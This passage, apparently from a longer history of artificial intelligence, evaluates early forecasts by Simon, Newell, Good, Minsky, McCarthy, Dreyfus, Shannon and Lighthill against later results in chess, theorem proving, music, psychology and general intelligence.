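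Those ideas amount to a search. The program tries each legal move, then each legal reply, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end for such things as material and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose whatever is best for that player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each side, means scoring

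35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions.

At 200 million positions a second, this would take about 160 days. Programs avoid most of the work by a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it ignores the other replies to that move. If it always tries the best moves first, it has to score only about

2 × 35⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ positions,

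which takes half a second. Real programs cannot order moves perfectly, since that would require knowing the answer, but they save enough to make a complete search to a useful depth possible. The Northwestern programmers gave up selecting plausible moves in 1973 and searched every legal move instead. Their program became stronger, and most of the leading programs followed.

Each gain in speed then allowed a deeper search. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article, traces Deep Blue back to a 1985 student project and says that speed grew by a factor of 4,000. In February 1996 Deep Blue could examine 100 million positions a second, but it still lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. For the rematch its designers more than doubled the number of special chess chips, to 480. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the new speed as 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue won the rematch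 3.5–2.5 on 11 May 1997.

Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. Its designers spent most of the time between the two matches working on the formula for scoring positions, with a grandmaster's help. But the formula only rated positions, and the machine found its moves by searching in a way no person could. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts Simon's programs, which searched a few lines selectively, with those that used "massive computing power to compensate for lack of chess knowledge".

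The prediction took 39½ years to come true instead of ten. No program of 1967 would have come close to winning the title even if the rules had allowed it to compete, so the prediction's exception for rules that barred computers does not excuse the error. One could argue that the exception still applies, since the official championship is for people and the 1997 match was not for the title.

According to Gobet, Simon was pleased by Deep Blue's victory but disappointed that it relied on brute force, and he called thirty years instead of ten a small error. The victory actually took nearly forty years, and *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon admitted he was off by a factor of four. He defended all four predictions when the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a reference. In their emails (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology"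 and said he would make them again "for the same reasons".

Simon's reasons for the prediction are harder to defend than its date. He expected a champion that chose its moves by human rules of thumb, and Deep Blue won without them. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, partly vindicated him in 2017. It searched selectively, as he had thought a good player must, and beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. But it learned which moves deserved attention by playing millions of games, without any rules of thumb written by people.

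### Theorems

Simple proofs soon became easy for computers, through an approach that Simon and Newell had dismissed. Newell and colleagues estimated that the best exhaustive method they knew would need hundreds or thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM computer with a systematic procedure that broke each theorem into ever simpler statements until it could check them directly. The program proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in under three minutes of calculation. Wang's procedure relied on a better theorem about logic, rather than on imitating a person or trying every possible proof.

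No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967. Sullivan (1997) reviewed the candidates from the following thirty years in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an internet mailing list. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them. The theorem is famous, but Appel and Haken devised the proof, and the computer did the checking that was too long for them to do by hand. The same is true of the proof, completed in 1988, that a pattern of points and lines called a projective plane of order 10 does not exist.

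Sullivan thought the closest match was the Robbins problem, which asked whether a certain short list of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had posed it at Harvard in the 1930s, and good mathematicians had failed to solve it. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory itself found a proof after about eight days of searching. Sullivan objects that the program did not discover the theorem, since Robbins had suggested it, but Simon used "discover" in his talk to mean finding a proof, and the program did that. The importance of the result is more doubtful, since it settled an old question in a small area of algebra.

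Nobody doubts the importance of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026. If the prediction required a theorem of such undisputed importance, it came true after 69 years, 59 years late. If the Robbins problem is enough, it took 39 years, almost exactly as long as the chess prediction. Alpöge steered the work but gave Claude only a direction, whereas Appel and Haken had given their computer a finished plan. A mathematician who contributed as much as Claude did would normally get at least a share of the credit.

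The independent checks on the 2026 proof confirm that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines. People still have to confirm that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is only a few lines long, so many mathematicians can inspect it. They cannot easily inspect the ideas behind it, which fits Maynard's view that no human yet fully understands the proof. Simon anticipated this division of labour in 1957, when he said the Logic Theorist's achievement was to find proofs, since "a simple algorithm could be devised" to verify them. Simple programs of that kind certified the Riemann proof, which a neural network helped to find.

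### Music

When Simon spoke, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson at the University of Illinois had already used a computer called ILLIAC to write a string quartet. For much of it, the program generated notes at random and discarded those that broke the rules of counterpoint, the art of combining melodies. Simon had not judged the quartet himself, but said a "competent judge" had told him it was "aesthetically interesting". That was one person's opinion, and it fell well short of the considerable value Simon predicted.

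On the most generous reading, the prediction came true within five years. The composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM computer in Paris to calculate *ST/10*, a piece for ten instruments first performed in 1962. Critics took Xenakis seriously, and the computer selected the notes. But he had written the formulas that set the probability of each note, and he edited the output, so most people would consider him the composer and the computer his tool.

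The American composer David Cope left more of the composing to the computer. From the 1980s he developed a program that analysed a composer's works, broke them into fragments and recombined these into new pieces in the same style. At the University of Oregon in 1997, 40 years after the prediction, a pianist played an audience one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by Cope's program and one by the music theorist Steve Larson. The listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the program.

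A listening test of this kind is close to Turing's game. It measures whether people can identify the composer, while Simon's prediction was about whether critics would value the music. A good forgery may deceive an audience but have little artistic value, because the ideas came from the original composer. A critic may also mark a piece down just because they know a machine wrote it. Services such as Suno now turn a written request into a finished song with vocals, but their popularity with users does not show that critics value the music.

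Simon did not say how many critics had to agree or whether they should know who the composer was. Depending on how these conditions are set, the prediction came true early, came true about thirty years late, or is still open.

### Psychology

Simon meant the prediction about psychology literally. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as denying that the comparison between mind and computer was a metaphor. He regarded a program that simulates thought as a theory of thought, just as a set of differential equations can be a theory in physics.

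The Logic Theorist shows what he had in mind. A program determines exactly which problems it will solve and how long each will take, so psychologists can compare its behaviour with a person's. Newell and colleagues found that their program could not prove theorem 2.12 from the axioms alone, but could when they supplied one earlier theorem as a hint. People also do better with hints and with problems in a helpful order. The three men acknowledged that the likeness was loose, since they had not fitted the program to data about people and had yet to test it more exactly. They argued in its favour that nobody had specified another practicable way of doing the task, but Wang's program invalidated that argument almost at once.

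Simon and Newell's approach dominated the psychology of problem solving until the mid-1990s. Researchers asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Newell spent his last years extending the approach to the whole mind with a system called Soar. But by the end of his life, Simon was disappointed. According to Gobet, he thought connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, and then neuroscience were overtaking his kind of psychology.

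The rise of neural networks does not count against the prediction as Simon worded it, since a neural network model is also a computer program. But the prediction was about most psychological theories, and those of personality, social behaviour and mental illness are still mainly in ordinary prose. Simon himself kept urging social scientists to replace vague verbal theories with computer models, which he would not have needed to do if the prediction had come true. Unless "qualitative statements" is stretched to cover every theory that describes people as storing and retrieving information, the prediction is already 59 years late.

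Recent programs may fit the prediction's wording but not its purpose. In 2025 researchers presented Centaur, a language model they had further trained on the choices of some 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. It often predicts people's choices better than specialists' models do. But nobody can tell from its billions of parameters what steps a person goes through, and Simon wanted a theory to describe those steps.

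### Chess and intelligence in general

The young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s cared about chess because they expected to find the core of human intellect in great play and then apply the same principles elsewhere. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled this expectation in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk. Feigenbaum and McCorduck objected that many brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play badly.

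This objection is weaker than it looks, because people may differ at chess mainly in how much they have practised, and all of them could still be using the same general abilities to learn and play it. Deep Blue is better evidence, since its mastery of chess gave it no other ability. IBM points out that Deep Blue's technology helped supercomputers with drug discovery and financial risk, but only the ability to divide a large calculation among many processors carried over.

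Simon and Newell tied all four predictions to one theory, that the common core of intelligence is heuristic search, or search guided by rules of thumb. If that were true, a program that mastered chess should have needed only modest changes to prove theorems or compose music. Instead, the successes came decades apart and by different methods: deep search for chess, recombined fragments for Cope's Bach, and a trained language model for the Riemann hypothesis. The rules of thumb also proved hard to extend. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how, after the early programs, Newell worked increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind.

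So the belief about chess was a worse mistake than the date. Computers did eventually become fast enough to beat the champion. But someone who shared the belief in 1957 and correctly predicted that this would happen in 1997 would have expected human-level AI to follow soon afterwards. McCarthy came to think that the field had wasted its opportunity. He compared computer chess to a genetics in which scientists had bred fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies.

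Games were still useful to AI when researchers used them to study learning. The computer Simon described in his talk as playing fair checkers was probably running a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which improved by playing against itself and adjusting the numbers in its scoring formula. AlphaZero learned chess with a much more powerful form of this method, and developers now use related techniques to train language models on math problems whose answers a computer can check.

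## Good, Simon and Minsky: human-level machines within a generation

Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions mostly concerned single achievements. In the same years, several researchers, including Simon, predicted when machines would match people at everything, or surpass them. These are the forecasts later writers most often quote as examples of early overconfidence.

### One summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten men spend two months the following summer studying what they called artificial intelligence. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth College, where the group would meet. Marvin Minsky, a young mathematician at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had founded information theory.

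In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, machines that improve themselves, and the role of randomness in creative thought. Like Turing, they considered programming a bigger obstacle than the size or speed of computers. They expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems if the right people worked on them together for a summer.

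Armstrong and colleagues judge that the plan would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. The proposers had as much experience of computing as anybody. They divided the problem into parts, knew that trying every possible answer would be too slow, and were used to reducing complicated problems to simple models that worked. Computers could already do calculations that had needed highly skilled people, so nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Researchers later used the term Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, for the observation that reasoning people find difficult may take little computation, while seeing and moving, which they find easy, take a great deal.

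There was reason for doubt even then. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such machines to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Turing had asked for over 13,000 times as much storage. Armstrong and colleagues also think the proposers wrongly assumed that, because they could formally model part of an everyday concept, they could model all of it.

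Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal's predictions were very wrong, because the tasks proved far harder than the proposers had thought and were still unfinished in 2014. That is a fair verdict on the proposers' optimism, but their only dated prediction was the "significant advance", which they never defined. Language models have not confirmed the undated conjecture about precise description, because their makers never had to describe language precisely.

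### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, was much more willing to give dates, though for something beyond human-level AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

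The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, Good thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, but it means he expected human-level AI and ultraintelligence to arrive close together, so his dates can be compared with other people's dates for human-level AI.

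Good expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working at the same time. Like Turing's child machine, it would learn from rewards and punishments. It would also need to be very good at language so that its teacher could instruct it quickly. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, tuned more accurately for stronger connections. Nobody builds neural networks that way, but he was right about neural networks and language at a time when most AI researchers were writing rules by hand.

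### Good's four dates

Good first gave a date in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mainly about the perceptron, a network devised by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. An experimenter trained it by strengthening the connections that had led to a correct response. Good was unimpressed by the evidence so far. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and there was only "a rumour" that a perceptron could tell squares from circles.

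Good nevertheless wanted to know how much money artificial brains deserved, which meant guessing the chance of success. He guessed that a "really useful" one would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½:

20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 years, and 20 × 1.5 = 30 years.

Counted from the lecture, that gives a range from 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date. Good was assuming that someone would build the machine within a hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", or more likely than not.

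His reasons were that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, that engineers could select designs intelligently while evolution was blind, and that existing programs had some limited success. As a reason for doubt, he gave the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion. His reasons for optimism suggest that an artificial brain is possible, but none of them implies that it would take twenty years.

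Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. This time he argued from evolution, which had taken billions of years to produce a baby but had spent only the last million or so in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's brain would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton's only slightly more than that.

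The argument is close to Moravec's paradox, because Good thought most of the difficulty lay in abilities that people share with lizards. But it assumes that abilities that took longer to evolve are harder to engineer, and that engineers must develop them in the order they evolved. Language models contradict the second assumption, because they prove theorems without first learning to navigate as a lizard does.

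Good also described what would happen if machine intelligence had a ceiling. Computers would still be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of what they wrote would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the language models of the early 2020s well. Good thought there was probably no such ceiling.

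In 1965 Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This is compatible with his best guess of 1978, though it sounds more cautious, since 2000 was the date by which he gave the event more than an even chance. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he again expected the machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. Muehlhauser quotes the predicted date from that paper as "c. 1994 ± 10".

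| Published | What Good dated | Date | Range | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | a really useful artificial brain | about 1979 | 1972–1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | a machine that sets off explosive progress | 1978 | none | 16 |
| 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | by 2000, more probable than not | none | up to 35 |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 | 1984–2004 | 24 |

Good's central date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970, so his predicted machine was further off in 1970 than it had been in 1959. He still kept to his original date in 1962, so the whole delay came after that. Some of it might come from his change of wording, since an ultraintelligent machine sounds harder to build than a useful brain. But the difference was small for Good, who had argued in 1959 that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was almost good enough to start the intelligence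 explosion.

All four forecasts failed. The systems of late 2026 can do some things that no person can, but they do not far surpass people at every intellectual activity, and obviously not at writing. The machine is now at least 32 years later than Good's date of 1994. If Good, a statistician, meant his "± 10" as a standard deviation on a normal curve, the delay is at least 3.2 standard deviations, and he would have given a delay that long a chance of about 1 in 1,500. His 1959 side bet, that someone would build a useful artificial brain within a hundred years, remains open until the late 2050s if "useful" is taken in his demanding sense.

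### Simon's twenty years

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which meant by 1980. He reprinted the passage in 1965, so some writers count the twenty years from then. The history magazine American Heritage (2001), for example, says he promised it "by 1985".

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the surrounding passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Simon expected this advantage to be greatest for work in rough or irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and for some problem solving and face-to-face services. It may seem odd that so much work would be left for people if machines could do any of it.

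People can keep their jobs even when machines could do them better, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or clear two plots of rough ground, while a worker can process five invoices or clear one plot. The machine is better at both, but each plot it clears means 50 fewer invoices processed, while each plot the worker clears means only five fewer. If machines are scarce, their owner will therefore use them for the invoices and leave the clearing to the worker.

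Simon's wording follows the same distinction: he began the sentence about "any work" with "Technologically" and the next one, about the jobs people would keep, with "Economically". He had also said in 1957 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The 1960 sentence is thus a forecast of human-level AI, and it goes beyond that because "any work" includes manual work.

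Simon wrote of "machines" in the plural, so he might have meant only that engineers could build some machine for each job, not that any one machine would be generally intelligent. On this narrower reading, the forecast was still far from true in 1980. According to American Heritage, nobody in the 1970s could come close to making a computer understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does.

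The context shows that Simon expected people to be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it. He did not expect machines to have replaced everyone by 1980, though readers who see only the famous sentence can easily take it as a prediction of mass unemployment.

### Minsky's generation

Minsky made two forecasts of quite different strength in print during the 1960s. In 1961, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." Minsky was 33, and he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. That doesn't refute the forecast, because he wrote "may", which rules out only the view that such machines were impossible or certain to take longer than a lifetime.

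In 1967 Minsky wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so the forecast was for 1992 to 1997. "Few" and "substantially" are imprecise, but the forecast was wrong even on a generous reading. In 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but computers still could not hold an ordinary conversation. One could argue that the description fits the machines of 2026, about two generations after he wrote it.

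Minsky had changed his mind long before his forecast came due. According to American Heritage, he admitted in 1982 that AI was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken. The same article says he added to his 1967 forecast that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", but it gives no source for the remark, which would have been a far bolder forecast than the one he published.

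### The *Life* magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky comes from "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", a 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. The first stage was due between 1973 and 1978, but no machine had reached average human intelligence by then.

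Darrach's article is unreliable. Muehlhauser lists several plain errors in it. Darrach misspelt the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot the article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Daniel Crevier wrote in a 1993 history of AI that Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

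People Darrach interviewed gave more damaging testimony. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that Darrach described watching Shakey roll down the hall, but the team was changing computers at the time and had never demonstrated anything for him. He also said many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the words attributed to him, and Crevier says Minsky vehemently denied the forecast as soon as he saw it in print. Minsky denied it again in an interview published in 1997, calling the quotation "made up".

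The three-to-eight-year quotation should not count as Minsky's forecast. Raphael could not know what Minsky had told Darrach, and Minsky had an interest in disowning a remark that embarrassed his colleagues. But Minsky denied it in 1970, years before the forecast could have failed, so he was not trying to escape a failure. The quotation also fits badly with his published prediction of "within a generation" three years earlier. He would have had to become several times more optimistic in that time, and no other source shows that he did. The quotation may be a garbled version of something he said about what would follow once a human-level machine existed, since rapid self-improvement was already a familiar idea from Good.

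Darrach added that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. This account also rests on Darrach's reporting, and a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists suggests that the 15-year estimate was not typical, since nearly three-quarters expected to wait more than twenty years.

Minsky's actual view in 1970 is harder to establish. In the 1997 interview, he recalled sharing McCarthy's view that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser looked for earlier evidence and found Minsky quoting a version of this remark no earlier than 1981. The oldest version from McCarthy dates from 1977, when he said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". By then people had already been disappointed by the optimism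 of the 1960s, so the remark is poor evidence of what either man had expected in 1970. Moravec even claimed that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

McCarthy's forecast of "five to 500 years" is almost impossible to get wrong. The top of the range is 100 times the bottom, compared with 2.25 times for Good's 1959 range, and nobody will be able to show that the forecast was too early until 2477. McCarthy's remark about Einsteins is more informative because it implies that progress depended on new ideas that nobody could schedule.

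The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published similar doubts in 1960, before most of these forecasts appeared. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work in close partnership until then, with five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

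## The sceptics' forecasts: Dreyfus, Shannon and Lighthill

Like Licklider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the Dartmouth proposer Claude Shannon and the mathematician James Lighthill doubted the early timetables, and they gave reasons to expect slower progress. They seldom gave dates, so their forecasts are harder to score than Simon's or Good's. Someone who says only that machines won't match people soon is right every year until they do. The sceptics therefore deserve credit mainly where they named a particular thing machines could not do and gave a reason that held up.

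### Why early success proved little

RAND hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the research that Newell and Simon were leading (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found quick success with simple tasks, followed by confident forecasts and then unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition had been hard from the start.

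Translation was the most expensive case. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem over the next ten years, but the researchers mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. A reviewer claimed that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed the proof, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so in 1963.

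Dreyfus argued that the early successes did not show that the remaining problems were of the same kind. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that the first man to climb a tree could, by that definition, claim progress towards reaching the moon.

Repeated disappointments do not prove this, because the remaining problems might just need more of the same work. So Dreyfus had to explain what people do that the programs did not.

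### What explicit rules leave out

Dreyfus's first answer was that people use information on the fringe of awareness. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. He noticed that a rook was undefended and only then began working through moves. They assumed an unconscious search had led him to the rook. Dreyfus asked why, if this search was fast and accurate, the player then switched to a slow conscious one. Dreyfus thought cues from all over the board had made one area look promising, even though the player had not examined them one by one.

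People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that simplified logic problems by ignoring minor differences, but they had sorted its twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves before it ran. Dreyfus objected that they had done the part that needed insight. A second program could do the sorting only if someone told it what mattered, and a third program would have the same problem.

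Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The listener makes the phrase only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus borrowed a harder example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, because people know too many facts for anyone to list.

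Bar-Hillel's argument has held up as a criticism of symbolic AI. The most determined attempt to write down common sense, the American project Cyc, began in 1984 and collected millions of statements without producing a program that understood ordinary language. His broader claim, about any imaginable program, held for about sixty years. In 2019 a language model chose the right meaning in about 90% of 273 test sentences that depend on similar knowledge, though nobody had given it a list of the sizes of things. One such sentence requires working out whether a trophy or a suitcase is too big when one won't fit in the other.

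Dreyfus was less convincing when he argued that the limit was permanent. In his example, someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but the decisive fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A machine that examined every possible fact would never finish, and one that excluded some would sometimes miss the fact that mattered. This shows that a machine can't be perfect, but people miss decisive facts too, so a machine might still do as well as a person.

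### Symbolic programs and digital computers

Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when his evidence concerned only programs with explicit rules. Muehlhauser reads him as meaning only such programs throughout, and judges his criticism of 1960s AI largely correct "for roughly the right reasons".

The original supports that judgement of the criticism, but Dreyfus also made a claim about digital computers themselves. He accepted that they could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain obeys physical laws and a computer can solve the equations. But in practice nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He concluded that major advances in the harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore credit his analysis but say that he pushed it too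 far. They give no weight to his later statement that he had never called AI's goals impossible.

Dreyfus's mistake was to consider only two ways of using a digital computer: following explicit steps of the kind people can report, or simulating the brain's physics. A neural network runs on a digital computer but does neither, because its behaviour comes from training. Dreyfus came close to this idea when he wrote that a computer could understand language only if someone programmed it to learn about the world. He then rejected learning as a solution because he thought that learning a language already required the human abilities he had described.

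The claim about digital computers held for about half a century. Digital computers running neural networks made large gains in recognising images from 2012 and in translation from 2016, and by the early 2020s they were running language models that could discuss almost any subject.

### Chess, ping-pong and the replies

Dreyfus reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. He added that no program could yet play even amateur chess, with two years left before Simon's deadline for a world champion. When Mac Hack beat Dreyfus in 1967, AI researchers were delighted, and one of their newsletters contrasted his defeat with the ten-year-old's victory. Dreyfus had been describing the programs of 1965, and although that description was out of date within two years, he was right to doubt Simon's deadline.

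He also claimed more generally that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He reasoned that any rule for ignoring unpromising moves would sometimes discard the winning one. He called this only a practical objection for chess, since a computer could in principle examine every possibility. Deep Blue still lost one game of the match it won in 1997. The last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions came in 2005, so the claim lasted about forty years. It failed because a program can stop losing to people without finding every winning move.

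The fullest reply was *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Papert, a mathematician at MIT, accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist, which is a fair objection to the argument about digital computers. Papert also mocked a 1967 article in which, by his account, Dreyfus argued that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong. If Papert reported the argument fairly, it was refuted in the 1980s, when an engineer at Bell Laboratories built a robot that played the game. In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people of varied ability.

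Most AI researchers ignored Dreyfus, and Muehlhauser found that those who replied often misrepresented him. His tone didn't help, since the title of his paper compared their work to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues quote the historian Daniel Crevier's opinion that the field might have acted on some of Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if he had been less aggressive. They also think readers in 1965 had good reason to doubt him, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts and such outsiders are usually wrong.

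### Shannon's different kind of computer

Shannon, an insider, raised some of the same doubts in a 1961 panel discussion, four years before Dreyfus's paper. Muehlhauser reprints his remarks. Shannon agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, but said that it would run much more slowly and that someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail.

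Shannon then listed differences between brains and the computers of the day. One wrong connection usually made a computer fail, while a brain could lose many cells and keep working. Computers did one small operation at a time, but much of the brain was active at once. Most computers were either digital or analog, and the brain seemed to mix the two. He suggested that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". In such a machine, a group of components would perform each function, and no single component would have a simple job that an engineer could describe.

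This describes a trained neural network well. Its knowledge is spread over many adjustable numbers, and engineers can often delete a large share of them with little loss of accuracy. Shannon also expected such a machine to be difficult to invent and to require "very penetrating insights".

Shannon was only partly right about the computer. The networks that transformed image recognition in 2012 ran on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once, as his comparison with the brain would suggest. But each transistor in those chips still has a simple, known function, and the diffuse functions are in the program the chips run. Because Shannon wrote "may", the survival of the digital chip doesn't refute him as clearly as it refutes Dreyfus.

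In 1963 Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two without a breakthrough in brain science, and there were none by 1983. He also expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. That was too hopeful, except perhaps for the specialised programs that companies began to buy around 1980. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

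John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, also on the panel, was even more sceptical. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" By the time he died in 2002, post offices were using machines to read many handwritten addresses, but with computers vastly more powerful than the 704. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have sided with the optimists at the time after a few hours with them, but that forty hours of study would have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce.

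### Lighthill's three categories

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving so many requests to fund AI that it sought an outside opinion from Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council published it with responses from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues 1973). McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. The second complaint is slightly unfair, since Lighthill discussed one doctoral thesis at length.

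He divided AI into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, which meant machines for particular practical jobs, such as reading print or working out the structure of chemicals;
- B, building robots, which included programs that imitated human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a table with coloured blocks;
- C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers compared models of the brain and mind with experiments.

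Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and in the study of the brain, though less than researchers had hoped. He thought robot building, which was meant to connect the two, had failed to do so. He predicted that over the next 25 years automation would move closer to engineering and the study of the brain closer to biology, until AI was no longer a single field.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to discover the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He doubted that the other work could flourish without it.

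### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program has more items to combine. Suppose that a program knows *n* facts and has to find a set of them that proves some statement. Each fact is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. With 10 facts there are 1,024 sets, and with 20 there are about a million. A computer that checked a million sets a second would deal with 20 facts in about one second. With 60 facts it would need

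2⁶⁰ ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 36,500 years.

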